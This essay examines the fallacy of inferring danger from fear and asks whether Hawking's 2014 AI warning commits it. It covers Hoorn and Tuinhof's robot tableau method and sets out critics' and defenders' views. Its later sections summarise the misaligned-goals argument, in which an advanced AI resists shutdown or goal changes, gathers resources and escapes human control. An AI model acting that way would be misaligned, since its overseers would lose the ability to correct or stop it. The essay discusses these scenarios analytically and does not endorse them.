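# Ex-consequentia reasoning and the fear of advanced AI: how the argument is built and how it is answered

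## Inferring danger from fear, and a famous warning about AI

Ex-consequentia reasoning is inferring danger from one's own anxiety. For example, a passenger in a crowded lift suddenly becomes anxious and concludes that the lift is unsafe. The lift is running normally and the passenger has noticed nothing wrong with it, so the anxiety is the only evidence. Clinical psychologists described this habit in people with anxiety disorders. Hoorn and Tuinhof (2019), in *A Robot's Sense-making of Fallacies and Rhetorical Tropes*, then found the same pattern in a well-known warning about artificial intelligence (AI) that the physicist Stephen Hawking gave in 2014. If they are right, Hawking's argument for taking the danger seriously is based on a feeling, with a justification added to it.

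### How the inference goes wrong

The passenger starts from "if there is danger, I feel anxious", which is roughly true. But concluding that the lift is dangerous requires the reverse, "if I feel anxious, there must be danger". In *Does emotional reasoning change during cognitive behavioural therapy for anxiety?*, Berle, Moulds and colleagues describe anxious reasoning as a slide from the first statement to the second, which are easy to confuse because they contain the same clauses. Lommen, Engelhard and Arntz (2015), in *Omdat het zo voelt* ("Because it feels that way"), a Dutch experiment with students who feared spiders, compare this mistake to reasoning that dogs have tails, so anything with a tail must be a dog. But cats also have tails, and heat, too much coffee or the memory of an earlier panic can similarly make someone anxious in a safe lift.

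A conditional is a sentence of the form "if A, then B", where A is the antecedent and B is the consequent. In *Basic structural fallacies*, Gibbons and Kingsbury (2024) use the example "if this shape is a square then its sides are equal in length". Someone can accept that conditional without believing that the shape is a square.

Suppose we now learn that the shape is in fact a square. We may infer that its sides are equal. This pattern (if A then B; A; therefore B) has the name modus ponens, and it works whatever sentences replace A and B. Suppose instead we learn only that the sides are equal, and infer that the shape is a square. This is affirming the consequent (if A then B; B; therefore A), and it can go wrong, because an equilateral triangle also has equal sides. The passenger in the lift has reasoned like this:

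> If there is danger, I feel anxious.
> I feel anxious.
> Therefore, there is danger.

The equivalent of the triangle is an anxious person in a safe lift.

The reversal is valid only if danger alone makes people anxious, just as an alarm proves there is a fire only if nothing else can set it off. The original conditional does not rule out other causes of anxiety, so the passenger is relying on an unstated premise that is almost certainly false.

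Logicians judge an argument's form separately from the truth of its premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A valid argument can have false premises. For example, it is valid to argue that all toasters are made of gold and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. A sound argument is valid and also has true premises, so its conclusion is always true. For example, felons cannot vote in some American states, and some professional athletes in those states are felons, so some professional athletes there cannot vote.

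Soundness is easy to get wrong. The encyclopedia also presents as sound the argument that all tigers are mammals, no mammals have scales, and therefore no tigers have scales. The argument is valid and its conclusion is true, but it is unsound because pangolins are mammals with scales.

An invalid argument can still have a true conclusion. All popes live at the Vatican; John Paul II lived at the Vatican; therefore John Paul II was a pope. The premises and conclusion are true, but the argument is invalid because a Swiss Guard who lives at the Vatican fits the premises just as well. The same form could be used to show that the Earth is a basketball, since basketballs are round and so is the Earth. Identifying this mistake shows that the argument has not established its conclusion, but it does not show that the conclusion is false. Assuming that it does is a further error, which logicians call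 the argument from fallacy. The anxious passenger's lift may still have a frayed cable, and someone has to inspect the cable to find out.

### Where the term comes from

The term comes from clinical psychology. Arntz, Rauner and Van den Hout (1995) used it in the subtitle of *If I feel anxious, there must be danger*, and the crowded lift is the setting of one of the short scripts in their experiment on how anxious patients judge danger. The observation is older. Gangemi, Dahò and Mancini (2021), in *Emotional Reasoning and Psychopathology*, quote an earlier description by the psychiatrist Aaron Beck and two colleagues of patients who expect to feel nervous asking someone out and take this as a sign that the request is risky. These patients infer a threat from anxiety they don't yet feel.

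The Latin means roughly "from the consequence." The anxious person reasons from an effect, the anxiety, back to a supposed cause. The name is easily confused with that of another fallacy, the appeal to consequences (*argumentum ad consequentiam*), which means judging a belief true or false by whether its truth would be welcome. A person who rejects a warning about AI because it is too horrible to be true is appealing to consequences.

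Emotional reasoning is the wider habit of treating any feeling as evidence about the world. Lommen and colleagues give examples from other disorders: a depressed person who feels worthless and concludes "I am worthless", or a person with an eating disorder who feels fat and concludes "I am fat". Ex-consequentia reasoning, in the narrow sense, is inferring danger from anxiety. Some psychologists, including Gangemi and colleagues, use both terms for the same mechanism.

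Clinicians took an interest in ex-consequentia reasoning because it might explain why unrealistic fears last. Most people who go through a traumatic event do not develop chronic post-traumatic stress disorder, and those who do often hold distorted beliefs that everyday experience ought to correct. Engelhard and Arntz (2005), in *The fallacy of ex-consequentia reasoning and the persistence of PTSD*, suggested that a vicious circle prevents this correction. The person feels fear, takes it as confirmation that something terrible is coming, and becomes more distressed, which then seems to confirm the danger further. The person never recognises the fear as a false alarm, a signal of danger when there is none. (The opposite error, overlooking a real danger, is a miss.) Avoidance probably makes matters worse, because a frightened lift passenger who takes the stairs from then on will not discover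 that the lift was fine.

All of this concerns people who can tell a researcher how anxious they feel and how dangerous a situation seems to them. It is harder to tell whether a public warning rests on inferring danger from fear, because readers usually have only the text.

### Hawking's words to the BBC

On 2 December 2014, in London, Intel and Hawking first demonstrated a new communication system, built to replace the decades-old one he used to speak and work (Intel, 2014). The BBC broadcast an interview with him the same day. Accounts differ slightly on the question that prompted the warning. According to Silicon Republic's *Stephen Hawking* (2014), a news report from the next day, the BBC had asked about the improvements to his system, which itself used a basic form of AI. The computer scientist Mark Bishop, in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, writes that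 the interviewer, Rory Cellan-Jones, asked how far engineers had come towards creating artificial intelligence. In both versions, the BBC asked about technology and not about Hawking's feelings.

Hawking began his answer by saying that the primitive forms of AI that already existed had "proved very useful", as Ingham and Mollard (2014) reported for the news agency AFP in *Artificial intelligence*. He then said he thought full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". His reason was that such an AI "would take off on its own" and keep redesigning itself at a growing pace. Humans, limited by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded", he said. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking right about dangers of AI... but for the wrong reasons* also quoted this last remark.

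Put in order, his sentences contain four steps:

1. AI becomes autonomous.
2. It redesigns itself, faster and faster.
3. It supersedes humans.
4. The human race ends.

This argument starts from the claim that AI becomes autonomous and adds three conditionals: if it is autonomous, it will redesign itself; if it redesigns itself, it will supersede humans; and if it supersedes them, the human race will end. The conclusion follows from these four claims by three applications of modus ponens. The argument is therefore valid, so an opponent has to dispute at least one of the claims.

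The tidy version is stronger than what Hawking said, though. He said that AI "could" end the human race, and in AFP's wording he prefaced this with "I think". He used "would" for the steps in between. He did not state the last conditional. He mentioned humans losing a competition with machines and the end of the human race, but he did not say how the first would cause the second, so the reader has to supply that connection.

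He also stated his conclusion before his reasons. People often do this, and a short television answer almost requires it. Someone who started from dread and then looked for reasons might speak in the same order, so we cannot tell from the order alone whether his dread came before his reasons.

Several of his words are also ambiguous. "On its own" might mean that an AI works without human input, that it chooses its own goals, or that it is beyond human control. To supersede humans might mean outperforming them, replacing them at work, or taking away their power over the future. A machine can beat every human at chess while its owners remain free to switch it off, so evidence that AI will outperform humans gives little support to the claim that it will take away their power.

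None of the sentences quoted here contains the word "fear" or mentions a feeling. Journalists added the emotional language. AFP's headline announced that Hawking's fears had stirred debate, and The Independent wrote that he "worries deeply" about machines that can outsmart humanity. To match the reasoning in the lift, Hawking would have to offer his worry as a reason for believing in the danger. He may well have been worried, but he does not do this in his reported words.

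He saw possible benefits in AI as well as dangers. In October 2016, at the launch of a research centre on the future of intelligence in Cambridge, he said AI might eradicate poverty and disease or might hasten the end of civilisation, according to the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. Bishop points out that the roboticist Kevin Warwick had already made a very similar prediction in 1997, in the book *March of the Machines*.

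### The charge against the warning

Experts split over the interview within days. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told AFP that the threat was not immediate but that machine intelligence would eventually surpass biological intelligence, with "significant existential risks" on the way. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI researcher and moral philosopher in Paris, thought the warning "over the top". He argued that AI stirs up emotion and worry because it changes how people live, and that Hawking had no evidence that autonomous technology would develop separately from humans. These complaints are independent, since a claim can stir strong emotion whether or not there is good evidence for it.

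Hoorn and Tuinhof later turned the point about emotion into a claim about logic. Their 2019 preprint, which the journal *Cognitive Systems Research* published as *A robot's sense-making of fallacies and rhetorical tropes* (2022), is about how a robot should respond politely when its user says something illogical or figurative. Hawking's warning comes in near the end as a hard case for such a robot, because Hoorn and Tuinhof read its chain of conditionals as the justification for a fear that was there first. (Their reference list dates the BBC's report of the interview to 2 January 2014, eleven months too early.)

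One remaining question is whether the warning is an argument from fear, which would run, "If AI is dangerous, I fear it; I fear AI; therefore AI is dangerous." Like the passenger's argument, this affirms the consequent and is invalid. The other question is whether the four steps of the chain hold. Even if Hawking's warning began in fear, AI might still become autonomous, redesign itself, supersede humans and bring about their end, and only evidence about each step can show how likely that is.

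## The view that fear of AI is an error of reasoning

Hoorn and Tuinhof wrote for designers of robots that talk with people, some of whom will be upset, so their account of the fallacy begins with what frightened people notice before they start to reason.

### How fear produces false alarms

The account borrows from signal detection theory, which describes how people decide whether a cue that matters (the signal) is present among cues that don't (the noise). A lift passenger hears a creak and has to decide whether it means trouble. The passenger may be poor at telling dangerous creaks from harmless ones, or may have such a low threshold for alarm that almost any creak passes it. Psychologists measure these two weaknesses separately. They use the share of real dangers that a person reports (the hit rate, H) and the share of harmless events that the person also reports as dangerous (the false-alarm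 rate, F):

> sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)
> threshold = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Suppose a calm passenger reports 84% of dangerous creaks and 16% of harmless ones, which gives a sensitivity of 2 and a threshold of 0. When anxious, the same passenger still reports 84% of the dangerous creaks but also 50% of the harmless ones, so sensitivity falls to 1 and the threshold to −0.5. The anxious passenger catches no more real dangers than before and raises about three times as many false alarms.

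Hoorn and Tuinhof argue that strong emotion of any kind makes people worse at detection, and that fear also makes them quick to see signs of danger. They attribute this first reaction to the limbic system, a set of brain structures involved in emotion. The neocortex, which handles reflection, then interprets the reaction. Reasoning leads to the conclusion "I feel anxious, so there must be danger", while a creative response may produce a metaphor such as "humans are robots". Joy, by contrast, makes people miss things, so a delighted user may overlook the signs that a companion is a machine and start treating it as a person.

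If this is right, a person may feel alarmed first and then come up with arguments for the danger to explain the alarm. A clever person can probably explain a false alarm well, so an impressive argument would not show that the fear behind it was well founded. This is the strongest idea behind the charge against Hawking, whose intelligence nobody doubted.

### Hawking's chain inside an anxious inference

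Hoorn and Tuinhof give each step of Hawking's warning a letter: AI is autonomous (A), it redesigns itself (B), it supersedes humans (C), and the human race ends (D). The conditionals A → B, B → C and C → D together yield A → D. They have no complaint about the logic of this part, which they call "logically sound", although "valid" is the standard word, since they go on to doubt every one of the conditionals. Their complaint is about the larger argument in which they place the chain:

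> If there is danger, I feel anxious.
> I feel anxious about AI (because A → B, B → C, C → D, and so A → D).
> Therefore, AI must be dangerous.

In this layout, the chain explains why the speaker is anxious but is not a premise about AI. The conclusion rests on the anxiety alone, so the larger argument is the argument from fear, which affirms the consequent.

A → D is only a conditional, so someone could accept it while believing that AI will never become autonomous. Hoorn and Tuinhof's general pattern for such chains includes the premise A, but their version of Hawking's chain leaves it out. Without A, the chain cannot show that AI is dangerous, which helps their reading that anxiety supplies what is missing. However, a speaker could instead add the premise "AI will become autonomous", which mentions no feeling.

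The reconstruction may not be fair to Hawking. Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* opens its discussion with his 2017 remark to *Wired*, "I fear that AI may replace humans altogether", but "I fear that" is also an ordinary way to introduce bad news.

### Testing the inference

Hoorn and Tuinhof's robot checks whether a user has reasoned badly by using a tableau, a method from the logician Evert Beth's work of the 1950s. The robot searches for a counterexample by assuming that the premises are true and the conclusion false, then breaking these statements into simpler ones. The tableau splits into branches wherever a statement could be true in more than one way. A branch closes if it contains a contradiction. If every branch closes, no counterexample exists and the inference is valid.

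Let *d* stand for danger and *a* for anxiety. The test of the anxious inference goes like this:

1. Assume the premise, *d* → *a*.
2. Deny the conclusion, *a* → *d*.
3. A conditional is false only if its antecedent is true and its consequent false, so line 2 gives both *a* and not-*d*.
4. Line 1 is true if *d* is false or *a* is true, so the tableau splits into a branch with not-*d* and a branch with *a*.

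Both branches now contain *a* and not-*d*. Neither contains a contradiction, so both stay open and give the same counterexample of anxiety without danger, as with the passenger in the safe lift.

In a valid inference, by contrast, every branch closes. For example, *a* follows from *d* → *a* and *d*. Denying the conclusion gives not-*a*. The branch with not-*d* then contradicts the premise *d*, and the branch with *a* contradicts not-*a*.

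The derivation in Hoorn and Tuinhof's 2019 preprint contains an error at the third line. Denying "not-*a* or *d*" gives "*a* **and** not-*d*", but the preprint has "*a* **or** not-*d*", even though its own list of rules handles a denied conditional correctly. The preprint's conclusion is still correct, because the inference from anxiety to danger is invalid. But a robot that copied the error would also reject valid inferences, even the inference from "danger implies anxiety" to itself, because the mistaken "or" leaves open branches that "and" would close.

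A tableau can only test the argument it is given. If the robot tested only the four-step chain, with "AI becomes autonomous" as a premise, every branch would close and the robot would find no fallacy.

### What the robot should say

Hoorn and Tuinhof want the robot to respond to a failed test more tactfully than a conventional program, which would return an error message. Their protocol has the robot keep two sets of beliefs, its own and those it attributes to the user. When the user says something that doesn't fit, the robot follows the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quality, that speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for, and presumes that the user is doing so. Hoorn and Tuinhof admit that this presumption is itself a fallacy, an appeal to ignorance, because the robot accepts the user's sincerity only because it lacks evidence against it, but they think conversation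 needs it.

The robot then runs the tableau. If a branch stays open, it asks the user whether the situation seems unsafe, whether they are really anxious, and whether they think the fear indicates a threat. If the answers are yes, the robot records that danger is "possibly true to user". This record can be accurate even if there is no danger, so the robot can store it without accepting the fallacy. It tells the user that it understands, but it names the fallacy only if the user asks.

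This protocol cannot handle Hawking's warning, as Hoorn and Tuinhof acknowledge. The robot can recognise a chain of conditionals and approve its form, but it cannot yet isolate a fallacy whose parts are all logically in order. They expected it to handle only clear-cut cases, and they left simulations and user tests for later. Hoorn and Tuinhof therefore found the fallacy in Hawking's warning by interpreting his words, not by applying the formal method, and they added the lines about anxiety themselves.

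### Mistaken beliefs behind the fear

Other critics look for the error in what frightened people believe about AI. In *AI Anxiety* (2017), Johnson and Verdicchio use the title phrase to mean fear that AI will get out of control. They name Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk among the public figures who have expressed this fear, and they trace it to three misunderstandings.

One error is "sociotechnical blindness", thinking about AI programs while forgetting the people and institutions around them. A trading program does nothing until somebody installs it in a stock exchange, and its trades matter only because people want money and the shares represent stakes in companies. Johnson and Verdicchio compare predictions of an AI takeover to imagining that trading bots could keep a global exchange running without investors or companies.

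Another is confusion about autonomy. Engineers may call a program autonomous because its programmer could not predict its results, or because it controls a robot that moves by itself, such as a vacuum cleaner. Non-experts hear the same word and imagine something with free will and interests of its own. Johnson and Verdicchio find this confusion among experts too. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro described a chess robot that would kill to avoid being unplugged and rob banks to pay for chess books. They ask who put the knife in the robot's hand, since someone must have built it with the necessary sensors, arms and software. Their criticism is only partly fair. Omohundro does use the humanlike word "drive", but he bases his argument on the robot's software, in which nothing in the scoring of outcomes counts against murder.

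They also object that frightening scenarios leave out the steps that would lead to them. People would first have to make many decisions about what to fund, build and connect, so nothing about computation makes the outcome inevitable. In the University of the Arts Helsinki's *AI does not threaten the world, but humans do*, the researcher Dominik Schlienger similarly objects that talk of autonomous machines hides what humans are doing.

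Johnson and Verdicchio nevertheless agree with part of the warning. They write that AI without adequate limits "can go out of human control", and that the more people depend on it, the worse the consequences of switching it off will be. They conclude that fear is justified but should be directed at the people who fund, design and test AI. This is a serious correction about responsibility, but it does not remove the danger, because careless people could still build a system that nobody can control.

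The psychologist Steven Pinker is more dismissive. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he calls fears of computers running amok "a waste of emotional energy" and argues that they project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. In his view, intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and the goals come from elsewhere. In humans, natural selection put intelligence and a taste for dominance in the same brain, so people assume that the two belong together. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* makes the same argument about the survival instinct, which AI did not evolve. In *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018), an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker compares the fear to a worry that jet planes, having surpassed eagles at flying, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle.

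Quillette's essay, by a psychologist, offers an evolutionary explanation for this projection. Strangers were dangerous to early humans, so it was safer to be wary of any trace of an unfamiliar mind, and more wary the more capable that mind seemed. The tracks of twenty people were scarier than the tracks of one. The essay points out that people also expect aliens and ghosts to be hostile, with no evidence about the motives of either. If this is correct, people would fear a highly capable AI whether or not it was dangerous, so their fear would not be evidence either way.

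This explanation does not fit well with Hoorn and Tuinhof's, though all these critics consider the fear a mistake. Hoorn and Tuinhof attribute anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human qualities in other things, to the cues people miss when they are happy. They expect frightened people to see machine qualities in other humans instead. But Pinker's argument and the Quillette essay's both depend on frightened people seeing a hostile human character in a machine.

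Some of their reassurances are also out of date. Pinker wrote in 2015 that progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow", which would leave plenty of time for safeguards, and in 2018 that he knew of no projects to build artificial general intelligence. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a psychiatric review, describes AI that imitates or even surpasses human creativity, reasoning and communication. Pinker's claim that engineers will have plenty of time depends on progress being slow, but his distinction between intelligence and goals doesn't, and it is still a serious argument.

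Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, also relied on slow progress in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (Scientific American, 2017). He added that every doomsday scenario needs a long series of ifs, any of which could fail, and that apocalyptic predictions have a "zero percent historical success rate". In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) reject the point about ifs because AI already does harm, but this hardly answers Shermer, who was writing about an apocalypse. The historical record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction. The success rate of such predictions would be zero however great the risk had been. Failed predictions of famine or war are better evidence, because people would have survived to count the successes.

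### A diagnosis of AI anxiety

Jo's review comes closest to applying the clinical idea of ex-consequentia reasoning to AI. Jo treats AI anxiety as a stress response rather than a separate diagnosis, and divides it into five kinds. One is existential and catastrophic anxiety about the future, and the others concern keeping up with the technology, losing one's job, distrust of AI systems, and the boundary between humans and machines. Jo writes that cognitive behavioural therapy addresses the catastrophic thinking, overestimated probabilities and selective attention found in AI anxiety. The therapist helps patients identify an automatic thought, look at the evidence for it and consider alternatives. Jo also reports that people who know more about AI tend to be less anxious about it. This fits Johnson and Verdicchio's view that misunderstanding contributes to the fear, although a correlation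 can't show that learning about AI reduces anxiety.

Jo's review also gives reasons for caution. It lists warnings from prominent experts among the things that strengthen existential fears. In those cases the warning came before the fear, whereas in Hoorn and Tuinhof's account Hawking's fear produced his warning. Jo also tells clinicians to work out whether a patient's fear reflects realistic risks or has grown out of proportion to the threat. A clinician can do this for a fear of lifts, because lifts have a long safety record, but there is no such record for AI more capable than humans. A psychiatrist would need an estimate of the danger from outside psychiatry before calling the fear of such AI excessive.

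### The charge that the ideas come from films

Hoorn and Tuinhof end their list of doubts about Hawking's chain by suggesting that most of its ideas may come from science-fiction horror films rather than deep knowledge of AI. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, gives a longer history in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. He writes that nuclear weapons are the only technology ever built that could threaten humanity's existence, and that films made after 1945, from *The Day the Earth Stood Still* to *Dr. Strangelove* and *Godzilla*, turned this threat into a general story about science out of control. Lewis thinks people now tell that story about AI. He assumes the warnings are wrong and asks only why people make them, so his history cannot count as evidence against the warnings.

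Films probably play some part in the fear of AI. Lemay, Basnet and Doleck (2020) concluded in *Fearing the Robot Apocalypse* that both popular images of killer robots and the real effects of automation influence AI anxiety.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long warned that AI could be catastrophic, but he also argues that fiction misleads people about it. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, on the site Read the Sequences, he writes that when he brings up advanced AI, more than half the time the first response is a mention of *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He argues that people treat these stories like historical cases, as if the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films had happened on another planet and might happen again here. They don't take the stories for prophecies, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of that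 war.

Yudkowsky's main objection is that a storyteller has to choose one detailed sequence of events, whereas a forecaster has to spread probability over many. He measures this in bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Establishing a scenario as specific as *The Matrix* might take 100 bits, about 98 of them just to pick it out as worth considering. Someone who begins by asking whether AI will put us in capsules has skipped the step that requires nearly all of the evidence. Yudkowsky admits to making the same mistake when he defended a prediction by protesting that a character in a Vernor Vinge novel had lost most of his hardware, forgetting that the character was fictional.

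This partly supports Hoorn and Tuinhof's suspicion. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is likely because it is easy to picture is treating a film as evidence, and so is someone who thinks it is unlikely because it sounds like a film. Screenwriters choose plots that people will pay to watch, whether or not the plots are likely. Judging a claim false or unsupported because of where the belief came from is called the genetic fallacy. As Yudkowsky says of Vinge's novel, the issue has to be argued "in its own right".

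Films also leave out some possibilities because audiences prefer a fight that the heroes can win. Yudkowsky quotes Nick Bostrom's remark that films hardly ever show humankind suddenly going extinct without warning, though this may be much more probable than human heroes fighting off an army of robots. Films may therefore make people too afraid of robot armies and not afraid enough of sudden extinction.

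## The view that the case for danger does not depend on fear

Even if Hawking was afraid of AI before he had any reason to think it dangerous, he later gave reasons, and none of them is about a feeling. Anyone who rejects his conclusion therefore has to say which of the reasons is false or doubtful.

### Whether the warning rests on fear

Hoorn and Tuinhof write of Hawking's warning that "the constituents are logically sound but the overall reasoning is not". A detective's argument would fail in this way if it correctly deduced that a thief had a key, then accused the butler because the butler has one. The deduction is valid, but the accusation affirms the consequent, since other people may also have keys.

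Hawking's chain is different because it is valid without the anxiety, and adding "I feel anxious" to its premises cannot make it invalid. Any case in which the longer argument had true premises and a false conclusion would also be a counterexample to the shorter argument, which has no counterexamples because it is valid. The reasoning is invalid only if the speaker stops using the links as premises and bases the conclusion on the fear instead.

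In Hoorn and Tuinhof's layout, the speaker feels anxious about AI "because" of the chain and then infers danger from the anxiety. But "because" implies that the speaker has a reason for the anxiety, unlike the lift passenger, who had noticed nothing wrong. A good reason would support the belief in danger directly, and anxiety cannot make up for a bad one. Hoorn and Tuinhof could answer that Hawking found his reasons afterwards, to justify a fear he already had, but their only evidence for this claim about his mind is the three sentences they quote.

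In October 2015 Hawking took questions on Reddit, and Tegmark (2015) published his answers in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. A biologist told him that "your fear of AI" seemed to come from imagining AI as a new species competing for resources, when only evolution makes living things compete like that. Hawking agreed that people should not assume AI will have the goals of evolved creatures. He then gave a different reason for concern, which he credited to Omohundro and which did not depend on his own fear: a very intelligent AI would probably try to survive and gain resources because these would help it achieve whatever goal it had.

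Hawking's critics also treat his warning as an argument about AI. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, disputed the claim that AI will escape human control, saying in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* that humans would "remain in charge of the technology for a decently long time". Hoorn and Tuinhof list seven doubts about the chain, and six of them are about what AI or humans might do, such as that people might prevent AI from becoming autonomous or that the two might coexist peacefully. The seventh, about horror films, concerns where the ideas came from. The other six would be irrelevant if Hawking's conclusion rested on his fear alone.

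Judged by his words, then, the warning is not an argument from fear.

### What the origin of a belief can show

Rejecting the warning because it began in fear would commit the genetic fallacy. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) describes a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study showed that she would otherwise lose the election. Her position may be right despite her poor motive.

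A belief is not probably false just because its source is unreliable. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time. Klement points out that a critic can argue from a belief's origin to its falsehood only if the source is wrong much more often than it is right. Fear of lifts may be such a source, but a critic can know this only from the safety record of lifts.

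The origin of a belief matters more when there is little independent evidence for it. In *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021), the philosopher Maarten Boudry compares two cases. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and the tobacco industry later used this history against other countries' bans. The history is irrelevant, because the evidence that smoking is harmful is overwhelming. In the second case, people at a Ouija board believe that a spirit is moving a glass to spell out messages, but psychologists have found that the participants move it themselves, with tiny muscle movements they are unaware of. This finding does not strictly rule out spirits, but it removes the participants' reason for believing in them. Boudry concludes that the causes of a belief are irrelevant only to someone with "rock-solid" independent grounds for it.

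The best defence of asking where Hawking's warning came from is probably that fear could have affected his judgement. Nobody has conclusive evidence about how a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, would behave, so someone who is already afraid might find each step in the argument more plausible than a calm person would. If we learned that Hawking was afraid, we should trust his estimates somewhat less.

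This matters more if we are relying on his judgement. The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* separates testimony from argument, since a liar's argument may be sound even though his testimony deserves little credit. Yudkowsky makes a related point in *The Genetic Fallacy* with the chess computer Deep Blue. We cannot check all the positions it considers, so we trust its moves because we know how its program finds them. Many people who heard Hawking on the BBC could not check his claims about AI either, and believed him because he was a famous scientist. They would have good reason to care whether fear had distorted his judgement, but a reader who can examine the four links doesn't need to trust him.

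### A dismissal by motive

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means a company gets rules written to suit itself, such as ones that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. If Sacks was right, people should discount Clark's word, but they would still not know whether AI is predictable.

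Sacks made similar charges in September 2026. He told reporters "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic with a warning that AI could end humanity (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had quit two months before his shares in the company would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising its value. This is evidence against a financial motive, but it does not show that the warning is true, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

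Sacks's best defence is that acting on the warnings does harm. In his reply to Clark, he blamed Anthropic for state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he called pessimism about AI a "self-inflicted injury" for the United States, as Fortune (2026) reported. Strict rules would be a mistake if they do a lot of harm and the danger is small, whatever Anthropic's motives are. But to make this argument, Sacks needs an estimate of the danger, which he cannot get by examining motives.

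Commercial interest also cannot explain every warning. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out that technology executives signed a well-known statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but so did many academics and others who do not share the executives' financial interests.

### The argument from misaligned goals

Hawking's four steps do not explain why an AI that outperformed humans would harm them. The usual explanation today is that its goals would be misaligned, meaning they would conflict with what people want. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument in five steps.

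The case for danger begins with the difficulty of telling an AI what we want. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then found that he could not eat. An AI might likewise follow its instructions exactly, but in a way its designers never intended.

The next step in the argument concerns instrumental goals, which an agent pursues only as a means to its final goal, the thing it ultimately wants. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals are likely to adopt many of the same instrumental ones. Suppose one AI's goal is to cure a disease and another's is to win at chess. Both will fail if someone switches them off first, and both would benefit from more computing power, so each has a reason to protect itself and gather resources. Each also has a reason to keep its goal unchanged, since an AI that stopped caring about chess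 would win fewer games.

This answers the objection that AI never evolved a survival instinct or a taste for dominance. The argument requires only an AI that plans well enough to see what would help it. Hawking made the same point on Reddit, as Tegmark records: "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He compared humanity to ants that would drown if someone who did not hate them built a hydroelectric dam and flooded their anthill.

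The third step in Swoboda and colleagues' version is that AI may improve itself until it is far more intelligent than humans. People will eventually notice that it is not doing what they meant, and will try to switch it off or change its goals. Either would stop it from achieving its current goal, so it has a reason to resist. If it is much better than humans at planning and persuasion, it will probably succeed, and people will be unable to regain control.

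These steps clarify Hawking's ambiguous words. The AI need not be autonomous in the sense of choosing its own final goals, because a badly specified goal from its designers is dangerous enough. But it does have to escape human control. To supersede humans, it has to take away their power over the future, and beating them at intellectual tasks is only a means to this. The argument also suggests how the last conditional, which Hawking left unstated, might be true, since people need land, energy and food to live, and an AI might use the same resources for something else.

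In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that even avoiding Midas's mistake and making the right wish would not be enough, because developers do not write goals into a modern AI. They train it, adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well on their tests, and it may come to want something other than what they rewarded. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food. That left humans with a taste for sweet things, and they later invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have equally unintended goals, which it could achieve better without us, and to win any conflict. They conclude that building one with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

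Critics can object that a goal may be useful to an AI without the AI pursuing it, that an AI with a small task to finish this evening would gain little from acquiring a power station, and that training might produce an AI that accepts being switched off. Swoboda and colleagues say only that AI systems are "likely" to adopt instrumental goals. Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident, so they must also show that training will almost certainly produce goals that are fatal to humans, and that nobody will discover and correct the problem in time.

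Most public disagreement about AI is about questions like these. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared more than 7,000 pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk. About two-thirds of the underlying disagreements concerned causes or forecasts, and only 11% concerned values. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

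One podcast's guests are not a representative sample. Koçak and colleagues also analysed what speakers said, which may differ from what convinced them. Some of the pessimists may have been afraid before they formed their views. But a listener who feels no fear can still check their claims about causes and make a different forecast.

### Inferring safety from calm

A lack of fear can mislead people too. Hoorn and Tuinhof trace another fallacy, the inverse error (if A then B; not A; therefore not B), to the signs that people miss when they are happy. Applied to danger, it would run:

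> If I feel anxious, there is danger.
> I do not feel anxious.
> Therefore, there is no danger.

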